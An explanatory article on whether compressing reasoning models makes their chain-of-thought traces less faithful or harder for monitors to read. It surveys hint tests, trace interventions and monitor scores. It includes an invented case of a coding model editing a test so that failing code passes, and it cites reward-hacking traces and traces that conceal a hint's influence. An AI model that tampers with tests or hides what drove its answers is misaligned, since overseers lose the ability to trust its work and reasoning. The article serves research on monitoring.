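# How model compression affects the faithfulness and monitorability of reasoning traces

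## What is model compression, and what could it do to a reasoning trace?

Model compression makes a trained AI model cheaper to run, but usually also less capable. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely, pruning removes some of them, and distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers have a particular reason to compress reasoning models, because these language models write out long working before they answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its model of the same name wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working per problem on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions.

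A reasoning trace, or trace, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, which many papers call the chain of thought. Developers read traces, or have software scan them, for signs of bad behaviour. But many people run compressed versions of the models whose traces researchers first examined. A compressed model might give the same answers as the original but write traces that reflect less of what drives those answers, so a monitor that works on the original might miss bad behaviour in the compressed version. Researchers have direct evidence on the explanations of quantized models and the traces of distilled ones, though only in some settings. The evidence is indirect for pruned models and for how well one monitor works on the same model before and after compression.

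### Why people read traces

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Most language models will write out steps if a user asks for them. Developers of reasoning models train them to do this, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, the reward depended on a correct final answer and on placing the working between the right tags, but not on the content of the working.

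In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see reasoning traces as a safety opportunity. Training pushes final answers to look helpful and harmless, so they will rarely reveal an intent to cheat, but a trace that isn't under this pressure may. But in the later training of DeepSeek-R1, a reward model for harmlessness scored the whole response, including the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a trace directly might make it a less reliable guide to how the model makes decisions.

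A monitor is a person or a second model that reads traces and flags suspect ones, so that the operator can block the response, replace it or look more closely. Korbak and colleagues cite traces that are easy to flag because they contain phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". They expect traces to be informative partly because models have to write out some of their reasoning. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, the computation for each token runs one way through a fixed stack of layers (a forward pass), and a result from a late layer can reach an early one only through a written token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the trace. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could complete without writing it down, but later training could remove this tendency.

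### Three ways to shrink a model

A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are usually stored in 16 bits each. Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it runs), in fewer bits. For example, a 4-bit quantizer might divide each weight by a scale of 0.1 and round the result to a whole number from −7 to 7. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2.34, which rounds to 2. When the model runs, it multiplies the 2 by 0.1 and gets 0.2, an error of 0.034. For weights between −0.7 and 0.7, the error never exceeds 0.05. Fitting a weight of 1.4 would require doubling the scale, which would also double the largest possible error for every weight that shares it.

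Practical methods therefore give each small group of weights its own scale. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, mostly compute one scale for every 128 consecutive weights when they quantize only the weights. They represent each weight as a whole number from 0 to 2^b − 1, where b is the number of bits, and divide the range of the group's values by 2^b − 1 to get the scale. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model of 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, plus a little for the scales. Developers can also quantize the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and grows with the trace.

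The damage depends heavily on the number of bits per weight. The smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion weights, lost an average of 1.36 points of accuracy across five benchmarks at 4 bits and 10.65 points at 3 bits, using the better of two standard methods in each case. They also suggest that long reasoning traces are particularly at risk, because every token feeds into the ones after it and small errors can build up.

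Pruning removes weights, by setting them to zero, or removes whole parts of a network. The share of weights removed is the sparsity. *OBC-Prune* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsities of 40% and 50%, and describes how a pruner chooses which weights to remove. The pruner runs the model on a small sample of text, the calibration data, and records the inputs X that reach each layer. If W is the layer's weights, the pruner looks for a sparser set Ŵ that keeps ‖WX − ŴX‖² as small as possible, so that the layer's output on the calibration text changes little. An exact search would take too long, so methods use shortcuts. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the size of the inputs it multiplies. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 2 scores 0.2, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining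 weights to compensate for the removed ones.

The choice of calibration text therefore matters. A weight that matters only in long reasoning looks useless if the calibration text doesn't require it, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute to this mismatch part of the sharp drop in accuracy when developers prune reasoning models with ordinary web text. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) found that traces written by the model itself made the best calibration data on nearly every benchmark tried. Nguyen and colleagues object that these traces include bad reasoning, so a pruner will protect the weights behind mistakes as readily as those behind correct steps. They instead sample 16 attempts at each problem and keep 128 problems that the model solves only some of the time. They then measure how much each sentence affects later predictions by hiding it from the text that follows. The sentences with the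 largest effect count for more in correct attempts and for less in wrong ones. This method still aims at correct answers and does not reward a trace for reporting where the answer came from.

Distillation produces a different model, a smaller student trained on the outputs of a stronger teacher, which here are reasoning traces. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual recipe. The developer collects questions with known answers, has the teacher write a trace and an answer for each, and drops every example whose answer is wrong. The student then trains on the remaining examples. At each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training raises the probability of the token the teacher wrote. This minimizes the sum of −log P(trace, answer | question) over the examples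 kept. Because the filter checks only the answer, a trace that reaches the right answer through a false statement stays in the training data, and the student learns the false statement too.

DeepSeek used this recipe on a large scale. It assembled about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning problems. It kept only correct responses to those problems and discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, because they were hard to read. It then trained existing open models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights on the full collection, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Compression researchers often use these R1-Distill models. Liu and colleagues quantized them and Nguyen and colleagues pruned them, so the "uncompressed" original in such an experiment is often already a distilled student.

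In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the trace and the teacher supplies its preferred next tokens, or a score, along the way. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a student trained on fixed teacher traces, by contrast, gets no guidance on how to continue after a mistake of its own, because the teacher's text never contains that mistake.

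### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Faithfulness is how far a trace reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that researchers cannot measure it directly because they cannot yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. They use indirect tests instead, such as planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the trace acknowledges its influence. Causal reliance is how much the answer changes when someone alters the trace, cuts it short or withholds it. Monitorability is how well a reader, human or machine, can tell from the trace whether the model is doing something of concern. Step accuracy is the share of statements in the trace that are factually correct, whether or not the model used them.

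These properties can differ within a single trace, as an invented example shows. A coding model has to write a function that counts working days, and its trace reads: "The test expects 12 and my function returns 11. According to the comment above the test, the expected value is out of date. If I change the test to expect 11, everything passes." It then edits the test. There is no such comment, so one of the three statements is false and step accuracy is two thirds. The prompt also contained a line threatening to reject any code that fails a test, and the model leaves the test alone when researchers delete that line. The trace never mentions the threat, so it is unfaithful. If the model edits the test just as often when researchers make it act without a trace, causal reliance is close to zero. The trace is still highly monitorable for test tampering, because it states the plan to change the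 test.

A monitor looking for sensitivity to threats would find nothing in the same text. Monitorability is always relative to some property the monitor is trying to detect, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition. Emmons and colleagues separate out two parts of monitorability, legibility and coverage, that a grader can score without naming a particular misdeed. Legibility is whether a human can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output.

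Real models show similar splits. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted misleading cues in multiple-choice questions and tracked the model's confidence in its final answer after each step of the trace. In some distilled models, the trace steadily raised confidence in the cued option without acknowledging the cue, so it was influential but unfaithful. In some models trained by reinforcement learning, the trace acknowledged the cue, but confidence was high from the start and hardly changed. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) separate step accuracy from the other properties because a doctor who reads a false statement in a medical trace could harm a patient, whether or not the model used that statement internally.

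### Less faithful than what?

A quantized or pruned model is simple to compare with its parent, which is the same model at full precision or with all its weights. Researchers can ask both models the same questions, and any difference beyond chance comes from the compression. But developers often retrain a model after removing whole parts of it, and then the retraining may account for some of the difference.

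For a distilled model, "parent" will mean the teacher, but the model can also be compared with the base student, the small model before distillation. Suppose that when a planted hint changes a model's answer, the teacher's traces acknowledge the hint 40% of the time, the distilled student's 25% and the base student's 10%. A headline could then accurately report either that the student is less faithful than its teacher or that distillation made it more faithful.

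Comparing a distilled student with its teacher is useful to someone who wants to replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. It cannot isolate the effect of distillation, because teacher and student usually differ in size and in most of their earlier training. That requires a comparison with the student before distillation (the base student), which researchers have not always included. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added this baseline to earlier experiments on mathematics, they found that distillation had lowered accuracy in most configurations, which comparing distilled students with one another could not have shown. Jiang and colleagues audit the base student, the distilled student and the teacher side by side.

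Researchers can also compare a distilled model with one of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. This comparison is the relevant one for a developer choosing how to obtain a small reasoning model. DeepSeek compared the accuracy of two such models, each with 32 billion weights, on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The distilled model scored 72.6%, and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Gaps like that complicate any comparison of traces, because a question that is hard for one model, which has to work through it in writing, may be easy for the other.

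### Two opposed expectations

Compression could plausibly make traces less faithful. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that quantization may disturb a model's explanations more than its task performance, because training optimizes task performance directly and faithful explanation only indirectly. The argument extends naturally to pruning, which aims to preserve each layer's output on a sample of text. Developers also tend to judge a compressed model by its benchmark accuracy, so a model that kept its accuracy but lost some of its ability to report its own reasoning would pass. *UniComp* (2026), which compares all three kinds of compression, lends this some indirect support. It found that retained performance was a poor proxy for retained reliability, though its measures of reliability covered areas such as safety and fairness,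 not the faithfulness of traces.

Distillation adds its own risk, because the student learns to reproduce sentences that at best described the teacher's reasons. If the teacher's traces often include a check of the result, the student will learn to write that it has checked, whether or not its answer depends on the check.

The necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues suggests the opposite effect. They predict that as models become capable of more complex reasoning inside a forward pass, fewer tasks will require them to write that reasoning down. By the same logic, a compressed model, being weaker, should need its trace for more tasks. Its answers should then rely causally on the trace more often, and a monitor should see more of the actual reasoning.

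How reassuring this is depends on what the monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues studied answers that required a trace, meaning the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without one. In a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these answers that were correct, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, yet the traces almost never acknowledged either influence. They suggest that a model may need its trace for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, but take account of the patient's age in a single forward pass at the end. They suspect that traces are dependable only for factors that themselves take many consecutive steps to work through.

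If that is right, a weaker model's trace contains more of its long calculations, but not necessarily more about a bias or a hint. Both expectations could then hold for the same compressed model, with causal reliance rising while faithfulness falls.

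## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures work on a compressed model?

To find out whether compression raises causal reliance while lowering faithfulness, researchers need a separate measure of each. Hint tests, which plant a cue in the prompt, measure one part of faithfulness. Interventions on the trace measure causal reliance, and monitor-based scores measure monitorability. All of these measures can mislead on a compressed model because compression can make answers less stable and less accurate. Either effect can change a score even if the traces report the model's reasons as well as before.

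### Hint tests

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a typical hint test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options as the target. Each model answered once without a hint and again with a hint pointing to the target. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor believes the target is correct. Another was a claim that the model had given the target as its answer in an earlier conversation.

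The hint counts as influential only if the answer changes and the new answer is the target. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the trace behind each switched answer and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. This gives the acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

A model could score 100% by crediting the professor's opinion in every trace, even when the opinion made no difference to the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, therefore also measured precision, which is the share of traces crediting the cue in which the answer had switched. DeepSeek-R1's precision was 63% when the cue was a professor's opinion. Precision matters especially for distilled models, because a student could learn the phrase "the professor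 suggested B, so I will choose B" from its teacher and use it whether or not it is true.

### Switches that the hint did not cause

Models sometimes change an answer even when nothing relevant in the prompt has changed. Most systems pick tokens partly at random, and even without that randomness, a trivial change of wording can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. When Chua and Evans added only the words "Please answer this question:" to the prompt, between 1% and 4% of answers changed, depending on the model. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 1.3%, while adding the professor's opinion switched 18.7% of its answers to the cued option. Chance could therefore account for at most about 7% of those switches. None of the ten models in this check was a compressed version of another. A compressed model could well be less stable than its parent, since compression errors may leave it with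 more near-ties.

An invented example shows how much chance switches to the hinted option could distort the comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 questions on which the parent model's answer without the hint differs from the hinted option. The hint causes 140 answers to switch to that option, and 105 of their traces acknowledge the hint, so the true rate is 75%. Another 10 answers switch by chance, and their traces rightly do not credit the hint. The test counts all 150 switches, so it gives 105/150, or 70%. The compressed model also has 140 switches caused by the hint and 105 acknowledgements, but it has 40 chance switches, so its score is 105/180, or 58%. Its score is 12 points lower even though it is just as faithful as the parent.

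Researchers can correct this by asking the same 1,000 questions again without the hint. About 10 of the parent's answers and 40 of the compressed model's will be the hinted option anyway. Subtracting those numbers from the denominators gives 105/140 for both models. Researchers still can't tell which of the 180 switches happened by chance, but they need only the number of chance switches to correct the rate.

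Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) use a cheaper correction in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which needs no extra runs. Let p be the share of answers that move to the hinted option when the hint is present, q the share that move to some other option, and n the number of options. The hint gives the model no reason to move to the other options, so the correction treats those moves as noise. It also assumes that noise is equally likely to land on any option other than the original answer. There are n − 2 options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, so chance should send a share q/(n − 2) to the hinted option. The fraction of switches that the hint explains is then

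α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) p)

and the corrected rate is the raw rate divided by α, with a ceiling of 100%. With four options, the compressed model in the example would send 80 answers to the two other options, so p = 0.18, q = 0.08 and α = 0.78. Dividing 58% by 0.78 gives 75% again. For the parent α is 0.93, and 70% also becomes 75%.

The assumption of evenly spread noise is doubtful for a damaged model, which may switch between its two most likely answers and hardly ever pick the others. The correction is then too small if the hint points to the runner-up and too large if it points to an option the model would never pick. Repeated runs avoid the assumption by directly measuring how often the model picks the hinted option. Young ran each question once without a hint and divided by all the switches, with no correction for chance.

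*CRoS (2026)* reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It also keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so a switch to the wrong hinted answer is less likely to be the model's own mistake. To compare a parent with its compressed version, researchers would have to keep only the questions that both models answer correctly without the hint. Otherwise the two rates would come from different questions, and the parent's set would contain most of the harder ones.

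Another option is to measure how much a hint influences the answer, rather than only whether it does. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time (2026)* samples many answers with and without the hint and measures the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's probability. If a hint raises option B from 30% to 60% and no other option becomes more likely, the distance is 0.3. The method then checks whether explanations attribute more influence to hints on the questions where hints had more effect. An unstable model still needs more samples than a stable one. With 50 runs per condition, a model that splits evenly between two answers will show an average distance of about 0.08 even if the hint has no effect, while a model that always gives the same answer will show zero.

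The mix of hints can also distort a comparison. In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 87.8% of the influential hints that came from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 31.0% of those that cited its own earlier answer. Its overall rate of 74.8% pools all the switched answers, so the hint types it follows most often count most. If a compressed version acknowledged each type as often as its parent but followed all five equally often, its overall rate would fall to 66.6%, the simple average over the five types. Comparing the models one hint type at a time avoids this problem.

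### Interventions on the trace

Hint tests show whether a trace mentions one known influence, but not whether the model used the rest of what it wrote. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by altering traces. The study collected 100 traces per question from a model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

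In the first test, early answering, they cut each trace after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and asked the model for an answer each time. They then plotted how often this answer matched the one given after the full trace. If the match is already near 100% with no trace, the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the trace. The result is summarized by the area between the curve and the 100% line, averaged over traces of different lengths, which is 0 for a model that ignores its trace. For example, if a four-sentence trace gives matches of 40%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% with zero to four sentences kept, joining these points with straight lines leaves an area of 0.30 above the curve.

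The scores varied widely by task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the area was 0.44, and the trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On easy grade-school science questions, the area was 0.02. Causal reliance on the trace did not simply depend on how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the area was 0.26, the second highest.

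For the second test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It was clearly using the trace. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as under early answering.

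In their remaining tests, Lanham and colleagues looked for hidden uses of the trace. They replaced it with rows of dots to check whether the extra tokens gave the model time to compute something it did not write down. Accuracy was no higher than with no trace. They also had a model reword the start of the trace to check whether the exact phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss. Accuracy stayed about the same.

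These tests measure causal reliance, not faithfulness, and Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace written after the model has settled on an answer could still be accurate. If cutting the trace changes a quantized model's answers more often than the original model's, as expected under the necessity argument, that would show that the quantized model relies more on its trace, but not that the trace describes the model's reasoning more accurately.

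Instability also affects the mistake test, because the model writes the rest of the trace afresh and its answer might change even if the inserted sentence is harmless. Researchers can check for this by having the model continue from the same point with the original sentence in place. Suppose the parent model changes 30% of its answers after a mistake and 5% after the original sentence, while the compressed version changes 40% and 15%. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves 25 points due to the mistake in both models.

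Reasoning models also complicate this test because they often check their own work. A model that notices the inserted mistake and corrects it will keep its answer, so the test will count it as ignoring the trace even though it read the trace closely. If compression weakens this ability, the compressed model will follow more mistakes to a wrong answer and appear to rely more on its trace. Researchers would have to read the continuations, or have a judge read them, to separate corrected mistakes from ignored ones.

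A newer version of the test registers effects too small to change the answer. *LIFT (2025)* replaces step i of a trace, lets the model write the rest again, and computes

s_i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where a is the original answer, q the question, r the original trace and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the altered one. If the change lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. This is more sensitive than counting changed answers, but the rewritten part still varies by chance, so a comparison with a compressed model needs the same control.

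Researchers have also used draft-to-answer tests on distilled models to check whether the final answer follows from the trace's conclusion. They have tested quantized models with CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the prompt that influence the explanation with those that influence the answer.

### Scores based on a monitor

An operator who wants to catch bad behaviour may not need a full account of the model's reasons. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI) treats monitorability as a property of the model and the monitor together. They note that a faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that cannot read French.

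Their score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the behaviour in question that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor does not flag. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags 80% of the bad runs and passes 90% of the good ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25, and one that flags every run scores 0. The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of this product. Guan and colleagues square it to penalize failures more sharply.

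They chose g-mean² over F1, a common measure that combines the true positive rate with precision, because F1 depends on how often the model misbehaves. If half of the runs are bad, a monitor that is right 99% of the time on both good and bad runs has an F1 of 0.99. If only one run in a hundred is bad, half of the same monitor's flags are false alarms, and its F1 drops to 0.66. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. A compressed model may misbehave more or less often than the original, so F1 could change even if its traces were equally easy to read.

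The score is simplest to use on tasks where the outcome shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor should find signs of it in the trace. Guan and colleagues also use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solution methods, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the trace. A wrong answer may still come from a valid method, so they use only problems that the model solves and set the true negative rate to 1. A weaker compressed model will solve fewer of these problems, and probably the easier ones, so researchers would again have to restrict the comparison to problems that both the compressed and original models solve.

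For hint tests, nobody can say for certain which answers the hint caused. Guan and colleagues therefore run each problem many times with and without the hint. Let P₁ be the probability of the hinted answer with the hint and P₀ the probability without it. The hint must account for at least a fraction

R = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

of the hinted answers. The monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least this fraction of them. Otherwise its sensitivity is the fraction it flags divided by R. The final score multiplies this by √(TNR₁ × TNR₀), where TNR₁ covers runs in which the model saw the hint but chose another answer, and TNR₀ covers runs without the hint. Averaging them in this way stops a monitor from scoring well by handling only the runs without hints correctly.

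In the earlier example, the compressed model has P₁ = 0.18 and P₀ = 0.04, so R is 0.78. If a monitor flags the 105 honest traces out of 180 (58%), its sensitivity is 0.58/0.78, or 75%. Sensitivity is also 75% for the parent, so the chance switches no longer lower the compressed model's score.

But R is only a minimum for the share of hinted answers that the hint caused, because the hint may also cause some answers that would otherwise have matched it by luck. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options when it has no hint. When given a hint, it follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it gives the hinted answer in 85% of runs. The hint caused 94% of those answers, but R is only 0.71, so a monitor that flags 71% of them gets a full score. If a parent never chose the hinted option without the hint, the same monitor would score only 0.71 for flagging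 71% of its hinted answers.

A less stable compressed model could therefore seem easier to monitor than its parent, which is the opposite of the error in the raw acknowledgement rate. Guan and colleagues recommend tasks on which the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, such as open-ended questions, and this matters more for a compressed model. They also compute the score only on problems where the hint has a positive effect. Those problems may differ between the parent and the compressed model, so a fair comparison would use only the problems that qualify for both.

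### Three rates for one model

The measurement method alone can substantially change the acknowledgement rate reported for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues measured 39% (according to Young), Chua and Evans measured 59%, and Young measured 74.8%.

The 59% figure applies only to the professor's opinion. Across the six other cues that Chua and Evans tried, the rate ranged from 0%, when the user asked "Are you sure?", to 34%, when the prompt contained a long argument for one option. Their judge was also strict and counted a trace only if it made clear that the cue led the model to choose its answer over another.

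Young offers three likely reasons for the gap of about 36 points from Chen and colleagues' result, even though both studies tested similar types of hint on the same two benchmarks. The hints in Young's study were more explicit, so the model may have been more likely to notice and mention them. The company serving DeepSeek-R1 may have updated the model between the studies. Young's judge also accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. Chen and colleagues' correction for chance cannot explain the gap, because it can only have raised their rate, which was the lower of the two.

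The choice of classifier alone can greatly change the measured faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from the 12 models. For DeepSeek-R1, a search for telltale phrases gave an acknowledgement rate of 91.6%. Adding a panel of three language models to review the traces the search missed raised the rate to 94.8%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer and gave a rate of 74.8%.

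The classifiers differ mainly on traces that mention a hint and then claim to reach the same answer independently. Young gives the example of a model that notes the professor's choice of B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the trace presents the agreement with the professor as a coincidence. For hints of this kind, the search combined with the panel accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only 2 that it accepted. The study has no human labels to show which classifier is more accurate. The stricter reading seems better for a hint test, because the answer did change when the hint was added, and a trace that claims independence is misleading about that.

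Young found that the choice of classifier could reverse rankings. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the search and panel, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. In Chua and Evans's early experiments, by contrast, changing the judge's instructions moved all the models' rates in similar ways, which would matter less for comparing models. A judge is more likely to treat a parent and its 4-bit version equally, because they probably phrase things more alike than models from different companies do. That is less safe to assume for a distilled student and its base student, because distillation changes the whole style of the trace.

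Comparing the parent's rate from one paper with the compressed model's rate from another therefore can't measure a compression effect of a few points. Researchers need to test both models on the same hints and score them with the same judge, and preferably with a second judge as well. The judge's settings also matter. The panel in Young's study saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, so it would miss an acknowledgement that a more long-winded compressed model made later.

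Even a well-matched comparison needs a lot of data. The 59% from Chua and Evans has a margin of error of 6.4 points, and the difference between two such rates would have a margin of about 9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70%, a study needs about 1,250 switched answers from each model. If a hint switches answers as often as the professor's opinion did for DeepSeek-R1, getting that many takes almost 6,700 questions per model. Young had 1,193 switched answers from DeepSeek-R1, but they came from 498 questions asked with several different hints, so they carry less information than 1,193 switched answers to separate questions would.

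### Does silence about a hint make a trace unfaithful?

A trace counts as unfaithful in all of these rates if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, December 2025) objects that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A trace has to leave things out because it condenses a computation spread across a large network into a few paragraphs, but it may still accurately describe part of the reasoning.

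If silence comes from lack of room, they argue, more attempts should eventually produce a trace that mentions the hint. They sample 128 traces per question and keep the n traces that end in the hinted answer. If c of those acknowledge the hint, the chance that at least one of k traces picked at random does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the small model Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. Two small Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, or a black square beside an option, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three.

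An operator monitoring a model normally sees one trace per answer. If 4 out of 40 traces acknowledge a hint, faithful@16 is 88%, but faithful@1 is 10%, so a monitor reading a single trace will find no acknowledgment nine times out of ten.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate a related objection, that the measure only picks out the few times a model happens to be faithful. They answer that such luck should produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas only the curve for the professor hint rose sharply. But the curves would look much the same if the traces mentioned some hints far more often than others. A model that acknowledges a hint in 13% of its traces has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. At 0.1% per trace, the chance is under 2%, so the curve would look flat.

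Zaman and Srivastava's judge is a bigger weakness. Against their own labels, it had 36% precision and 31% recall, so most of the acknowledgements it reported were not there and it missed most of the real ones. Faithful@k is particularly vulnerable to false positives because it needs only one success in k attempts. They repeated two of their other tests on traces without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, but those tests did not include faithful@k.

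Their causal evidence is stronger. They took traces written under the hint that never mentioned it, and gave each to the model along with the original question, without the hint. They then compared the probability of the hinted answer with its probability after the model's ordinary trace:

indirect effect = average of [p(hinted answer | question, hinted trace) − p(hinted answer | question, ordinary trace)]

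When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The traces that didn't mention the hint therefore carried part of its influence to the answer and were not purely an afterthought. But a trace can do this by arguing for the hinted option on other grounds, as in the influential but unfaithful traces that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found. Someone reading such a trace would not learn that the professor's opinion had influenced the answer.

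The Alignment Forum post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why a model might leave out a hint even if it has no tendency to conceal it. Openly available reasoning models usually begin by restating the key points of the prompt, often including the hint, and have little need to mention it again on a question that takes fewer than 500 tokens. If so, the acknowledgement rate depends partly on how much of the prompt a model repeats, and compression could change that without changing how the hint affects the answer.

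The objection is a good reason not to treat the acknowledgement rate as a complete measure of faithfulness. It is a much weaker defence of monitoring, because a monitor that needs to know about the hint will miss it whether the trace is unfaithful or just incomplete. A comparison between a parent model and its compressed version could report both the acknowledgement rate and the indirect effect. If the acknowledgement rate fell and the indirect effect held steady, the compressed model's traces would still be shaping its answers, but readers would learn less from them about why it gave those answers.

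To save computing power, Zaman and Srivastava ran some of their tests on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B, and again found that the model often did not mention the hints. They did not test the full-precision parent, so the result cannot show whether quantization contributed to this.

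## Does quantization make a model's explanations less faithful?

In the most direct comparison so far, quantization made models' explanations slightly less faithful on average. Wang and colleagues compared six models with their quantized versions and found that average scores fell by a few percent on three measures of faithfulness. One quantized model's score more than halved, while many others barely changed or improved, and which models got worse often depended on the measure. These were ordinary chat models writing short explanations, so the evidence on reasoning models is indirect.

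### The models and the three measures

The six models come from two families, Llama3 (with 8 and 70 billion weights, or 8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B and 72B). Wang and colleagues quantized the weights with three common methods. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and estimates which weights it can round with the least effect on the output. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and scales them up before rounding, so they lose less precision. The third method, from the bitsandbytes software library, keeps unusually large values at 16 bits and rounds the rest. Using these methods at 4 and 8 bits gave five quantized versions of each Qwen model and four of each Llama model.

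Each model wrote two kinds of explanation. The first was a short reasoning trace, written because the prompt told the model to think step by step before answering. The questions came from eSNLI (does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?), HealthFC (does a document support a health claim?) and ECQA (multiple-choice questions that need common sense). Comparing each of the 28 quantized models with its parent on all three datasets gives 84 comparisons. The second kind was a counterfactual example, in which the model makes a small edit to a text to change its own answer about it.

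One of the two measures for step-by-step explanations is a hint test. Wang and colleagues planted a cue, such as a suggested answer, and counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer changed and the explanation did not name the cue. But they divided by all explanations, not only those whose answer changed. If s is the share of answers that change and a is the share of those whose explanations acknowledge the cue, then

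hint score = 1 − s(1 − a)

A model that never follows the cue therefore scores 100%. GPT-2, a small early language model, scored 99% or 100% on three tasks in a similar test in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) because the cue did not affect its answers. Those answers were hardly better than guesses. The hint score can fall because a quantized model mentions the cue's influence less often, because it follows cues more often, or because its answers switch by chance.

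The other measure, CC-SHAP, needs no cue. Parcalabescu and Frank designed it to check whether the same words in the prompt drive both the answer and the explanation. They hide different combinations of the prompt's tokens and record how the probability of the model's output changes. This gives each token j a Shapley value φ_j, which is its average contribution over those combinations. They divide by the total to get each token's share of the influence,

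r_j = φ_j / Σ|φ_i|

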